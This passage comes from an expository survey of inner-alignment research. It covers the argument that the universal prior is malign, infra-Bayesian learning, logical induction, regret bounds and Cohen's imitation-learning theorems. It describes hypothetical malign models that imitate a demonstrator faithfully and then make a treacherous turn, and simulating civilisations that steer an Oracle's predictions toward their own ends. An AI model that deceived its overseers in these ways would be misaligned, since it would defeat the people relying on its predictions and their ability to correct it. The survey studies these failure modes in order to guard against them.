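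His main disagreement was about the direct program. A short program has to recognize important decisions in all kinds of universes. Christiano argued that simpler code than any that did this could look for some other pattern, such as the most energetic events, and agents could place their messages there. He also argued that describing a prior within itself usually takes more code than describing a simple universe with life. Cohen thought that agents who emerge from simple physics involve a similar overhead. He estimated the difference between searching for important data and searching for the agents' messages at 8 to 15 bits.

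The participants in this exchange can establish little by estimating. Cohen's ranges alone add up to anywhere from 47 to 277 bits for the agents and from 18 to 100 for the direct program, while Christiano thought the comparison favored the agents by a very large margin. The central question is which of two kinds of pattern is easier to describe, but nobody has specified the language for describing them, and neither side offered an actual program to measure.

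### Reasoning about an uncomputable prior

In 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked how agents inside a program could carry out such a plan at all. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, the agents can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use a computable approximation. The agents' actions affect the universal prior, but it isn't clear that they would affect the approximation.

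Practical methods tend to favor fast programs, because users can't wait for a program to simulate billions of years of history. The agents' own program is short but extremely slow, so a practical method may give it almost no weight. So the agents can affect the universal prior, which they can't reason about properly, but not the faster methods that they can reason about.

The difference in speed also makes the simulations less useful to the agents. Suppose the agents simulate a user who is running the agents' own program. The simulation contains a copy of their world, along with the user's world and everything else the user is running, so the copy always lags behind the original. By the time they see the user read a signal from the copy, the corresponding moment in their own world is long past. They would have to predict what the user will need in the distant future, because they can't simulate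 it in time.

Commenters replied that the agents don't need a full simulation. In chess, a program's best move depends on the opponent's reply, which depends in turn on the program's later moves. The program can play well without following this chain to the end, even if it treats moves beyond a certain depth as random. The agents could likewise study users in general terms, working out what kinds of worlds and decisions are common.

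nostalgebraist answered that small approximations sometimes change a result completely. When air flows past a wing, its internal friction is tiny, but a calculation that sets the friction to zero misses the thin layer of slow air at the surface and gets the forces on the wing wrong. Agents who approximate users, who in turn approximate the agents, might introduce an error of this kind at every level. One defender of Christiano's argument agreed that this was the crux. He thought that the approximations were probably harmless, but wasn't extremely confident.

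Christiano and other researchers have studied "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that lets randomized programs reason about one another without contradiction. One commenter doubted that this would help the agents. In some games of mutual prediction, such as rock-paper-scissors, the only consistent solution is for everyone to choose at random, so the agents might be able to send only noise. Another commenter answered that many situations have a few stable solutions, and the choice among them could carry plenty of information. Neither commenter gave a formal model of the agents and the user.

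A designer could try to exclude the agents by considering only programs below a certain length and running time. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) noted that the error bounds still hold relative to programs within those limits. But such limits would usually exclude the true hypothesis, an exact simulation of our own universe, along with the slow malign ones.

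### Whether the agents would bother

Even if the agents could carry out the plan, they might have better uses for their resources. Simulating other universes in enough detail to copy their data could take an immense amount of computation. Xu replies that the agents could do much of this computation once and use it for many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. However, if copying a target's data requires very precise historical detail, it could take much more computation.

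Civilizations with opposing aims might also cancel one another out. Xu thinks that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision, because weight falls so steeply with program length. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that they usually wouldn't interfere with one another. This would reduce an advantage of hundreds of bits by about 7, which is again a small loss. Wyeth considers the need for such coordination a real obstacle, because agents in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

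nostalgebraist raised a further doubt about motive. If the agents also use something like the universal prior to work out where they are, they are potential victims of the same trick. A civilization that decides to manipulate others can expect similar civilizations to reach the same decision and manipulate it. All of them would do better if none of them tried, so perhaps none would. This would not restrain agents who rely on some other method themselves and find users who trust the prior naively. Christiano said that his own main uncertainty was whether any advanced civilization would want to do this.

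### The simulation argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the danger doesn't depend on program length. In his story, humans have built an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighboring alien civilization unjustly demands territory, and by any ordinary calculation the humans would easily win a war. They ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight and if they give in.

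The Oracle reasons that other civilizations may simulate moments like this one. A simulation that contains only the Oracle and its observations would take little computation, so there may be a million for every real crisis. The Oracle concludes that it is almost certainly in one of them. It then infers that the people running the simulations probably have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. They would reward advice to give in by showing the Oracle a satisfied President. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and the humans in the real world follow its advice.

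In this version, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's, one can be enough if it is easy to locate in a simple universe. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many real crises and infinitely many simulated ones, and Matolcsi regards the universal prior as a way of comparing them. He considers the two arguments otherwise the same.

This makes the worry more general, because a different prior wouldn't remove it. It also avoids nostalgebraist's objection about uncomputable priors. But it requires an Oracle that takes the simulation argument seriously and acts on the result. Matolcsi doubts that the problem will have practical consequences any time soon, and thinks a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

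### Whether we should share the belief

Kosoy once argued that if the universal prior is a good guide to what is probable and most of its weight is on malign simulations, we should believe that we live in one, but later retracted the argument. Wyeth started from a similar view, that if a sound method of reasoning predicts that simulators will interfere, we should expect it too, and the prediction isn't an attack.

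Wyeth partly changed his mind because the universal prior does not account for the learner being part of the world it models. Under this prior, the data might just as well come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, so a sensor attached to a decision-maker is a surprising source.

The hypothesis about the agents removes most of this surprise, because such agents would imitate only data that matter to a decision-maker. If the surprise amounts to 50 bits, the prior favors the agents by a factor of about 10¹⁵ because the data matter to a decision-maker, a fact that any human reasoner would take for granted. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a conscious being must have a conscious creator because it could so easily have been a rock.

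Wyeth is still not convinced that the attack would succeed. The other universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, since a very late date may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about what happens in other universes. Even then, success depends on whether the laws of their universe take more bits to describe than our particular predictor does, and Wyeth finds no clear answer. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

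Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that the agents could have a large advantage even if both universes have the same laws. If an advanced civilization runs a trillion simulations of our world, each about as easy to specify as the original, the simulations together have a trillion times the original's weight. The civilization can also stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from a version it has left alone, so experience without interference would never count against the hypothesis.

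Wyeth replies that the program must also specify the moment of interference. Fewer than 2ᵏ moments have a description shorter than k bits, so easily described moments become rarer as time goes on. A learner should therefore eventually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. This happens slowly, because the length of a date's description grows only with the date's logarithm. The learner could continue to expect interference for many years, and could expect it again around important events.

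The prior depends on the choice of programming language, which is another reason not to adopt its conclusions automatically. In Xu's version, the agents look for users whose language happens to give the agents' universe a short description. A high weight may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice by the person who set up the prior. The weight could still be right, but there is less reason to treat it as evidence about our own situation.

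According to Matolcsi, the humans' evidence may also differ from the Oracle's. In his story, a farmer who has lost his land to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence a machine. The Oracle answers that the farmer probably doesn't exist apart from the one sentence it has heard him speak. A simulation that contains only the Oracle explains the Oracle's experience but not the farmer's, so the two can reasonably reach different probabilities.

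Even if we accepted the Oracle's probability, we might have good reason not to act on it. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations of a crisis for every real one, and a good decision in the real one does a million times as much good. The chance that the crisis is real is about 0.1%, but the expected benefit of a good decision is about 1,000 times as great in the real case. Someone who wants to do the most good should therefore decide as if the crisis were real. Matolcsi thinks he was probably in a short simulation while writing about the subject and might see a supernatural message when it ended, but by the same reasoning he would turn down a $100 bet on seeing one.

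Some commenters on Wyeth's post thought a better decision theory could also protect a learner, because simulators have no reason to simulate a learner that never gives in to them. Others objected that the learner has to rely on its prior to know what situation it is in. To the learner, a malign hypothesis is a belief about what will happen next, and the learner can't set that belief aside without some other source of beliefs.

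The consensus algorithms discussed so far choose their top set by posterior weight alone, without weighing the stakes in this way. If malign programs had the advantage Christiano describes and alpha were not low enough to compensate, these programs could fill the top set even if the designers had good reason to disregard them.

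## Guarantees that do not need a true hypothesis

Some researchers accept that every hypothesis a learner can hold is wrong somewhere, so they look for guarantees that do not require realizability. Most of the guarantees they have proved concern total reward, average accuracy or consistent beliefs, but a learner can do well on any of these and still cause a catastrophe.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described an older approach that assumes the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run pattern. Under this assumption, Bayesian learning sometimes has guarantees even when its hypotheses are wrong. She considers the assumption unrealistic because everything interesting in the real world happens before the world reaches equilibrium. The assumption also fails in a world where one mistake has permanent effects.

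### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes learning some properties of the true environment, such as "every other bit is a 0", instead of learning the environment itself. While an ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. In the simplest case, the set contains every distribution that has a certain property.

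Suppose a learner sees 100 bits. Before each bit it can guess 0, guess 1 or pass. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1 point, and passing earns nothing. The learner's hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the other bits. The learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score over this set. That policy guesses 0 on the even-numbered bits and passes on the others, which guarantees 50 points. No policy can guarantee more, because the set includes a distribution in which the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses.

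Now suppose the odd-numbered bits come from a device that runs a copy of the learner's program and always outputs the opposite of its guess. A Bayesian learner that considers 0 or 1 even slightly more likely on these bits will bet and lose every time, so it ends with 0 points. It can't learn to avoid these losses, because no hypothesis simple enough for it to run can predict the device. The infra-Bayesian learner still gets its 50 points.

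Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. In her view, Bayesian learners are wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for them to compute.

An infra-Bayesian learner usually has many such sets, each with a prior weight. It values a policy by finding the lowest expected reward within each set and averaging these minimums by weight. According to Kosoy, if the real world lies in one of the sets, the learner will learn this and exploit it. One hypothesis has to be right about something useful, but it can leave everything else open. For example, a hypothesis could describe how Sally treats dangerous tools without specifying her opinions on butter.

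In return, the learner gets a lower bound on its expected reward. The bound may be worthless if the hypothesis allows a danger that no action reduces. One commenter gave the example of a meteor that might come through the roof at any moment. Suppose two actions have worst-case values of 0.7 and 0.5 under a normal hypothesis with 95% of the weight, and both are worth 0 under a hypothesis with 5% that allows a meteor. The averages are 0.665 and 0.475, so the first action still ranks higher. If the learner instead put both possibilities in a single set, both actions would have a worst case of 0 and it would have no reason to prefer either. Designers therefore still have to decide which uncertainties get weights.

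### Updating on evidence

Planning for the worst case also requires a new update rule, as an example by Diffractor and Vanessa shows. The learner sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments but has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". After tails, saying "tails" is clearly right. The table shows the expected rewards of the two answers after heads.

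| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", judged before the toss | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", judged before the toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads", after an ordinary update | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", after an ordinary update | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the toss, the learner should plan to say "tails" whatever happens. Once heads comes up, an ordinary update discards the tails branch, so the two answers look equally good and the learner may abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale λ is the probability the distribution gave to what happened, and the offset b is the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. The value of an answer is λ times its expected reward from here on, plus b. In the example, λ is 0.5, and b is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, so the learner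 gets the first two rows of the table again and keeps to its plan.

The framework can also handle some cases in which other agents predict the learner, which is one of the obstacles to realizability that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Under the hypothesis, the predictor can predict anything, but the learner gets infinite reward if a prediction is false. The learner plans for the worst case, and a false prediction is never the worst case, so it acts as if every prediction will be right. Kosoy told Filan that the basic version fails when the outcome depends on what the learner would do in a situation with probability zero.

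### A first implementation

Infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent, presented in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent plays slot machines with two arms. In one test, the probability of a payout changes at every step in an unknown way, but stays between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more, because an adversary might lower that arm's payouts once it switched. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

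In the main test, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worst case. It is compared with Bayesian agents that have a definite prior. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

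| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior, but its caution increases its regret when most worlds are safe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

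The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing. The unlucky Bayesian agent gave the risky world a weight of 1%, and a consensus algorithm with an alpha of 0.001 would have included that hypothesis in its top set from the start. The result supports planning for the worst case in general more than it supports infra-Bayesianism over the other cautious schemes. The implementation also works only with small hypothesis sets and with decisions that have no lasting consequences, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of steps.

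### Whether partial hypotheses keep out malign ones

Infra-Bayesianism addresses Demski's objection that no realistic hypothesis predicts everything. It is less effective against the argument that malign hypotheses have more weight. The learner assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, so a hypothesis with most of the weight can still determine what the learner does.

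Suppose a benign hypothesis with 10% of the weight allows that opening a valve might kill someone. Its worst-case values are 0 for opening the valve and 0.5 for leaving it closed. A malign hypothesis with the other 90% assigns 1 to opening it and 0.5 to leaving it closed. The weighted averages are 0.9 for opening and 0.5 for leaving it closed, so the learner opens the valve. If the designers merged the two hypotheses into one set, the worst-case values would be 0 and 0.5, and the learner would keep the valve closed. But then any hypothesis in the set, however implausible, could block any action by predicting disaster. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same problem and limits it by ignoring hypotheses with very low weight.

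In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano expected that a useful bound would have to work without assuming realizability, but he was "fairly uncertain" that infra-Bayesianism would achieve this. He did not argue that point in detail. He worried more broadly that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer probably works by reasoning about which aspects of reality matter for prediction. Reality itself may not work that way, so we might have good reason to reject the algorithm's predictions. He also feared that attackers would exploit any difference between the prior that designers write down and the designers' actual beliefs.

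Kosoy answered that the learner should arrive at an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that models only the parts of reality its computing resources allow. If we still disagreed with its predictions, she argued, either we would be wrong or we should use a different algorithm. She thought a prior only has to match our beliefs well enough, and that infra-Bayesianism clears up many of the philosophical confusions that Christiano feared attackers would exploit. She conceded that she could not yet specify the right prior, and thought that specifying it would take us "most of the way to AGI".

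Her answer explains why a compact predictor doesn't have to include a false story about the whole world. It doesn't show that partial, benign hypotheses would outweigh malign ones, and neither she nor Christiano gave a calculation. Kosoy's own sketch of an algorithm that queries the human still assumes a known minimum prior weight for the true hypothesis.

### Prediction as a market

Logical induction removes the realizability assumption, but only for prediction. Garrabrant and co-authors introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the traders are programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time doesn't grow exponentially. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make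 unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a long calculation produces a series of digits, and every second digit is 0. If the market kept pricing "this digit is 0" at 0.9 for those digits, a trader could buy a share each time and earn 0.1 on each, and its total profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore move toward 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes this argument for any pattern that a polynomial-time method can find. A trader that exploits only the pattern in every second digit is enough, just as a partial hypothesis is enough in infra-Bayesianism.

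The guarantee applies only in the limit and sets no deadline for learning a pattern. *Logical Induction* includes a lemma showing that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days. A market could therefore price a true warning at 0.01 on the one day when somebody relies on it, or on a million such days, and still satisfy the definition.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and co-authors construct has a counterpart to malign hypotheses. Its prices respond to traders' bets, so a program that bets well for years can accumulate enough money to push one price in the wrong direction at a moment it selects. The program loses money by doing so, but someone may have acted on the price by then. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

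### Regret compared with the best expert

Methods for prediction with expert advice are much faster and come with explicit numbers. The learner follows the advice of one of N experts at each step, chosen at random according to their weights, and reduces an expert's weight whenever its advice turns out badly. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a standard method keeps the learner's expected total loss over T steps within

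√((T/2) × ln N)

of the total loss of the best expert. The difference is the learner's regret. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, and none of the experts has to be right about everything.

With 100 experts and a million steps, the bound is about 1,517, or 0.0015 per step. An average this low still allows a fatal mistake. A learner that matches the best expert at every step except one, and kills someone at that step, has a regret of at most 1, or one-millionth per step.

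The designers could give a fatal mistake a loss of a million instead of 1, but the bound grows with the range of possible losses, so it would also become a million times as large. The learner would need about 2.3 trillion steps to bring the average bound back below one unit per step, and the theorem still wouldn't exclude a fatal mistake on the first step.

The comparison with the best expert can also hide the damage, because it uses the losses that each expert's advice would have brought in the situations that actually occurred. If a machine destroys a factory on the tenth day, every later day is equally bad whatever the experts advise, so the machine's regret stops growing and its average regret falls toward zero.

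Researchers in reinforcement learning often compare the learner with the best policy followed from the beginning, which counts the lost factory. But no learner can guarantee low regret by this measure if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two identical switches destroys the factory and the other starts production. A learner with no other information presses the wrong one half the time. Kosoy told Filan that optimality guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the learner can't do anything irreversible. Infra-Bayesian learners need a similar assumption or an outside source of information, such as a human they can ask.

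### Weaker updates and close approximations

A smaller change is to keep ordinary hypotheses but let the data count for less. A tempered posterior does this by raising each hypothesis's likelihood to a power below 1 before multiplying it by the prior weight. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for linear regression uses this method.

In the earlier example of the fair coin, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between Low and High by 1.5. Tempering with a power of 0.1 reduces this factor to 1.041. With alpha at 10⁻¹⁴, Low then drops out when heads lead by 796 instead of 80. The average time until one of the two hypotheses drops out grows with the square of the lead, so it rises from 6,400 observed tosses to about 634,000. Tempering delays the dropout by a factor of about 100 but doesn't prevent it, and the imitator has to ask about 100 times as many questions before it happens. Reducing alpha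 to 10⁻¹⁴⁰ without tempering would have exactly the same effect, because the two hypotheses start with equal weight.

Tempering helps more when one hypothesis is slightly better than the other. Suppose the coin lands heads 52% of the time, so that High is closer to the truth. Ordinary updating still multiplies the odds of Low against High by 1.067 per toss on average, because rare runs of tails have a very large effect. So the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't apply to High. With tempering at a power of 0.1, the average factor falls to 0.999, so the expected inverse of High's weight no longer rises and the proof applies. The chance that High ever drops out is then at most two in 100 trillion, even though High is false.

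This guarantee does not need a true hypothesis, but it protects the most accurate hypothesis whether or not that hypothesis is benign. If Low is the benign one, it still drops out, after about 20,000 observed tosses instead of 2,000. The designers also need to know how small the power has to be, which is below 0.2 in this example and closer to zero if the two hypotheses are more nearly tied. Tempering also makes the learner slower to reject a malign hypothesis after a treacherous turn, because a mistake that would normally divide the hypothesis's weight relative to its rivals by 1,000 divides it by only 2.

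Theorem 2 can also protect a benign approximation for a limited time without tempering. Suppose a benign hypothesis has prior weight w, and the demonstrator is never more than 1 + δ times as likely to take an action as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis were true, the chance of losing it would be at most α/w. Any particular series of n answers is at most (1 + δ)ⁿ times as likely to come from the real demonstrator as from the hypothesis. The chance of losing the hypothesis within n answers is therefore at most

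(1 + δ)ⁿ × α/w.

For Low, α/w is two in 100 trillion. With the fair coin, heads is 1.25 times as likely as Low predicts, so the bound stays below 1% for only about 120 answers. With the same α/w and a hypothesis that never understates an action's probability by more than 1%, the bound stays below 1% for about 2,700 answers. The imitator in the travel agency experiment asked only about 487 questions, so approximate realizability could be enough for a long run if the wrong hypotheses drop out as quickly as they did there.

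The condition is strict, however, because it applies to every action the demonstrator might take, including rare ones. A hypothesis that is accurate on average still violates the condition if it assigns almost no probability to even one of these actions. Designers can't confirm the condition by testing, because rare actions may never occur in the test.

### Lists of hypotheses that include the learner

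Some theorists have kept the realizability assumption and tried to make it true. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to solve the game-theory problem of players who have to predict one another.

A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so there is no contradiction.

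Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. A Bayesian agent that plans optimally over this class can also be computed with the oracle, so the class includes environments that contain other such agents. Each of these agents gives the others' behavior a positive probability. This removes the obstacle that kept AIXI from considering a world with a second AIXI in it.

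*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) extends the result to agents with more than two possible actions and observations, and also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. "Limit-computable" means that a computer can approach the right answer by revising its guesses, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached it. A real machine could therefore only approximate such an agent, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

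Kosoy considers reflective oracles fragile because the agents have to agree in advance on the same type of oracle and prior. Human demonstrators and ordinary institutions have made no such agreement. She thinks infra-Bayesianism might avoid this problem because it doesn't require agents to describe one another exactly.

Even where a grain of truth exists, it provides realizability only in the weakest sense, because an environment full of other agents could still have an extremely small prior weight. The larger class may also help malign hypotheses. nostalgebraist doubted that agents inside a program could reason about a learner that uses an uncomputable prior. In a class built on reflective oracles, those agents can consult the same oracle as the learner, so this obstacle may disappear.

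## Whether imitating a human makes the assumption realistic

Reflective oracles expand the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain the learner. Cohen instead has the learner predict only what a human demonstrator does. The imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator, as he notes in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, so a model of the demonstrator doesn't have to contain the computer that runs all the models.

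### Leaving the computer out of the model

A model of the demonstrator takes the history as given and predicts only her next choice. When the imitator at the help desk answers a message, that answer becomes part of the history. The model has to predict what the demonstrator would do after that answer, but it doesn't have to predict the imitator's own answers, which would require repeating the computations of all the other models.

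Cohen adds that even a learner that models the whole world could leave its own computer out of the model. If the computer's walls never break while it runs, a model of the world outside it, conditioned on the walls holding, can be called the true model just as reasonably as a model of everything. The smaller model loses no weight, because it predicts the observations just as well.

The conditional model predicts slightly better than the complete model until something breaks. If the chance of a break is one in a billion per step, the complete model assigns that probability to a break and the conditional model assigns zero. After a million steps without a break, the conditional model has gained about 0.1% in weight relative to the complete one. If a visible break then occurs, the conditional model loses all its weight. The argument therefore works for normal operation but not for a malign hypothesis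 that attacks through the hardware. The conditional model must also still describe the rest of the world, including anyone who tries to predict the learner.

In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski asked whether Cohen was assuming that the computer has no causal influence on the person it imitates. He thought a theory that puts the computer outside the universe has little bearing on the practical problem. Cohen replied that he had meant "realistic in theory", and that he didn't think anyone could in practice compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. He said he was working in a setting without the realizability problem and had not solved that problem. He also argued that the computer is not among the most complex or important causes of a person's behavior.

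Demski's question is most troublesome when the demonstrator is influenced by things the history doesn't record. Suppose the imitator's answer annoys a client, who complains to the demonstrator over lunch. The imitator doesn't observe the lunch, so an exact model must also capture how likely clients are to complain in order to give the correct probabilities for the demonstrator's next choice. In an extreme case, the demonstrator might keep a second copy of the imitator at home and base her decisions on its output. A correct model of her would then have to run the imitator, which runs the model.

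Few demonstrators would do that, so Cohen's claim removes the strict form of the problem in ordinary cases. But the model has to cover more than the demonstrator herself, because much of what she does depends on the world around her.

### When it matters who chose the action

Cohen's formal answer to Demski was that his theory concerns a "fair" demonstrator, whose behavior doesn't depend on the operation of the computer. Theorems 4 and 5 assume this fairness condition. The other three theorems allow the demonstrator's behavior to depend on who chose the earlier actions, but then the list of models must include one that predicts her reactions correctly.

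Demski gave an example in which fairness fails. A person supervises a self-driving car and must take over when it signals. She might handle a difficult maneuver well if she had been driving all along, but crash if she had to take over while sipping a drink. Cohen replied that the imitator learns what she does when she has to take over, so if she would crash then, the car will crash whether or not it signals.

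The imitator accurately copies the wrong behavior. Suppose a driver crashes in one of 10,000 such maneuvers when she is attentive and one of 100 when she is surprised. An imitator that learns from her surprised driving will crash 100 times as often as she would if she had driven the whole way. Theorem 5 would normally limit such an increase, but it doesn't apply here because her driving depends on who was in control a moment earlier.

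Cohen's remedy is to warn the driver a few steps in advance. She would sit in a simulator and act as if she were driving until the car handed over control, and a small team could do this for many cars. False alarms would increase the number of calls. Cohen expects that a driver with five seconds to orient herself would crash about as rarely as an ordinary driver. Demski doubted that the procedure would rule out every exploit by a malign hypothesis.

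Fairness can also fail in the environment. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* pointed out that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. For example, a client might notice that some replies arrive within a second and others after ten minutes, and trust them differently. Designers could delay the fast replies, but they can't be sure of finding every such difference.

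### How much evidence it takes to identify one person

Even without the computer, the true model may be one of an enormous number of candidates. Demski expected that many models would still fit a large amount of data, and that only a few of them would imitate the person exactly. A figure of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates came up in the exchange.

A set of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates is small by statistical standards. Each bit of evidence can halve it, so about 332 bits are enough to pick out one candidate. But running that many models would take an impossible amount of computing power.

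Christiano's estimate is much less favorable. In the same discussion as the comment about physical differences, he put the prior weight of the correct model of the demonstrator below 2^(−10¹⁴). A program with that weight would be 100 trillion bits (12.5 terabytes) long. He later used a trillion bits as an example of a model's size. The table is based on the assumption that watching a person provides 10 bits of evidence per second.

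| Prior weight of the true model | Bits of evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 33 seconds |
| 2^(−10¹²) | 1 trillion | 3,200 years |
| 2^(−10¹⁴) | 100 trillion | 320,000 years |

Eighty years of continuous observation would yield about 25 billion bits. Christiano's estimate requires 4,000 times as many, and his later example requires 40 times as many. The shortfall would be larger in practice, because people sleep and some of what they do is random. Both Cohen and Christiano expected designers to condition on relevant facts before relying on the theorems, and data about other people could supply what humans have in common. But learning what is peculiar to the demonstrator would still require evidence about her.

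Christiano did not explain his figure, which seems better suited to a detailed copy of a brain than to a description of behavior. In the theorems, any program that gives the human's actions the right probabilities counts as the true model, whether or not it copies the brain. The probabilities only have to be right in situations that can arise. The model's weight under the universal prior depends on the length of the shortest such program.

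Her behavior can't be as complex as Christiano's figure suggests, at least over one lifetime. At 10 bits per second, a list of everything she does in 80 years takes 25 billion bits, or about three gigabytes. If none of her choices is random, a program that outputs this list predicts her perfectly for her whole life.

The list doesn't help an imitator, though, because many other lists begin the same way and continue differently, and the learner can't identify the right one until the human has made every choice. The list also gives no answer for situations the human didn't face. A useful model has to be simple enough for the learner to find early and exactly right about everything that comes later, and nobody has shown that such a model of a human exists.

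### If the best model is only close

Cohen and colleagues left open whether a model that is only close to the demonstrator would be enough. The bound for benign approximations, (1 + δ)ⁿ × α/w, indicates how close it would have to be. If α is set to one hundred-thousandth of the model's prior weight, w, then keeping the chance of losing the model below 1% over 10,000 answers requires that the model never understate the probability of any of the demonstrator's actions by more than about 0.07%. Over a million answers, the limit is seven parts in a million.

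The assumption is hard to satisfy for humans, because no simple model predicts every typing error or sudden change of mind. Designers could limit the damage by having the model give every action a minimum probability, say one in 100,000. A single unexpected action could then divide the model's weight by at most 100,000. But the model could no longer rule out any action. If all the other models in the top set predicted a catastrophic action with certainty, the imitator would take it with a probability of one in 100,000. Each new treacherous turn would bring the same risk, so this minimum might be acceptable against a handful of malign models but not against a million that turn at different times.

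### Starting with demonstrations

Even an exact model may start with a tiny weight. Cohen and colleagues propose an opening series of demonstrations to raise it. Malign models can't do harm during this period because the imitator isn't acting. Suppose there are a million models with equal weight. If each demonstration rules out half of the remaining wrong models, the true model has most of the weight after about 20 demonstrations. If each rules out only one, 1,000 demonstrations raise the true model's weight only from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,000.

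Cohen argued in the online discussion that learning would at least start quickly. He expected that if the first observation were a paragraph of his own comment, at least half of the models that initially outrank the truth would predict something else. Most wrong models of a person would likewise mispredict almost everything that person does.

Christiano agreed that this would work for a while, but thought the fast phase had to end if there were any treacherous models. Competent treacherous models would make very few mistakes, and none during training. Since the practical value of the scheme depends on the fast phase, he wanted a theorem about it. Cohen replied that it might be hard to state one without assuming the claim he had made informally.

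The two agree that demonstrations can't remove malign models that copy the human demonstrator perfectly throughout. If those models have 999 times the prior weight of the true model, the true model can never have more than 0.1% of the total weight, however long the demonstrations last.

Demonstrations still help a lot if this ratio is moderate. A true model that started with a weight of 2^(−10¹⁴) could, with enough data, reach 0.1%, and an alpha of 10⁻⁵ would then keep the chance of losing it below 1%. But the designers have to guess the ratio to set alpha, because they can see the surviving models' weights but don't know which model is true.

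### Whether the human model would outrank its rivals

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a plain model of a human should outrank malign hypotheses. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, while training pushes an advanced imitator toward a good one.

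This is a good reason to think a correct model of a typical human is benign. It has less bearing on whether that model ranks first, because a malign model imitates the human equally well until its treacherous turn.

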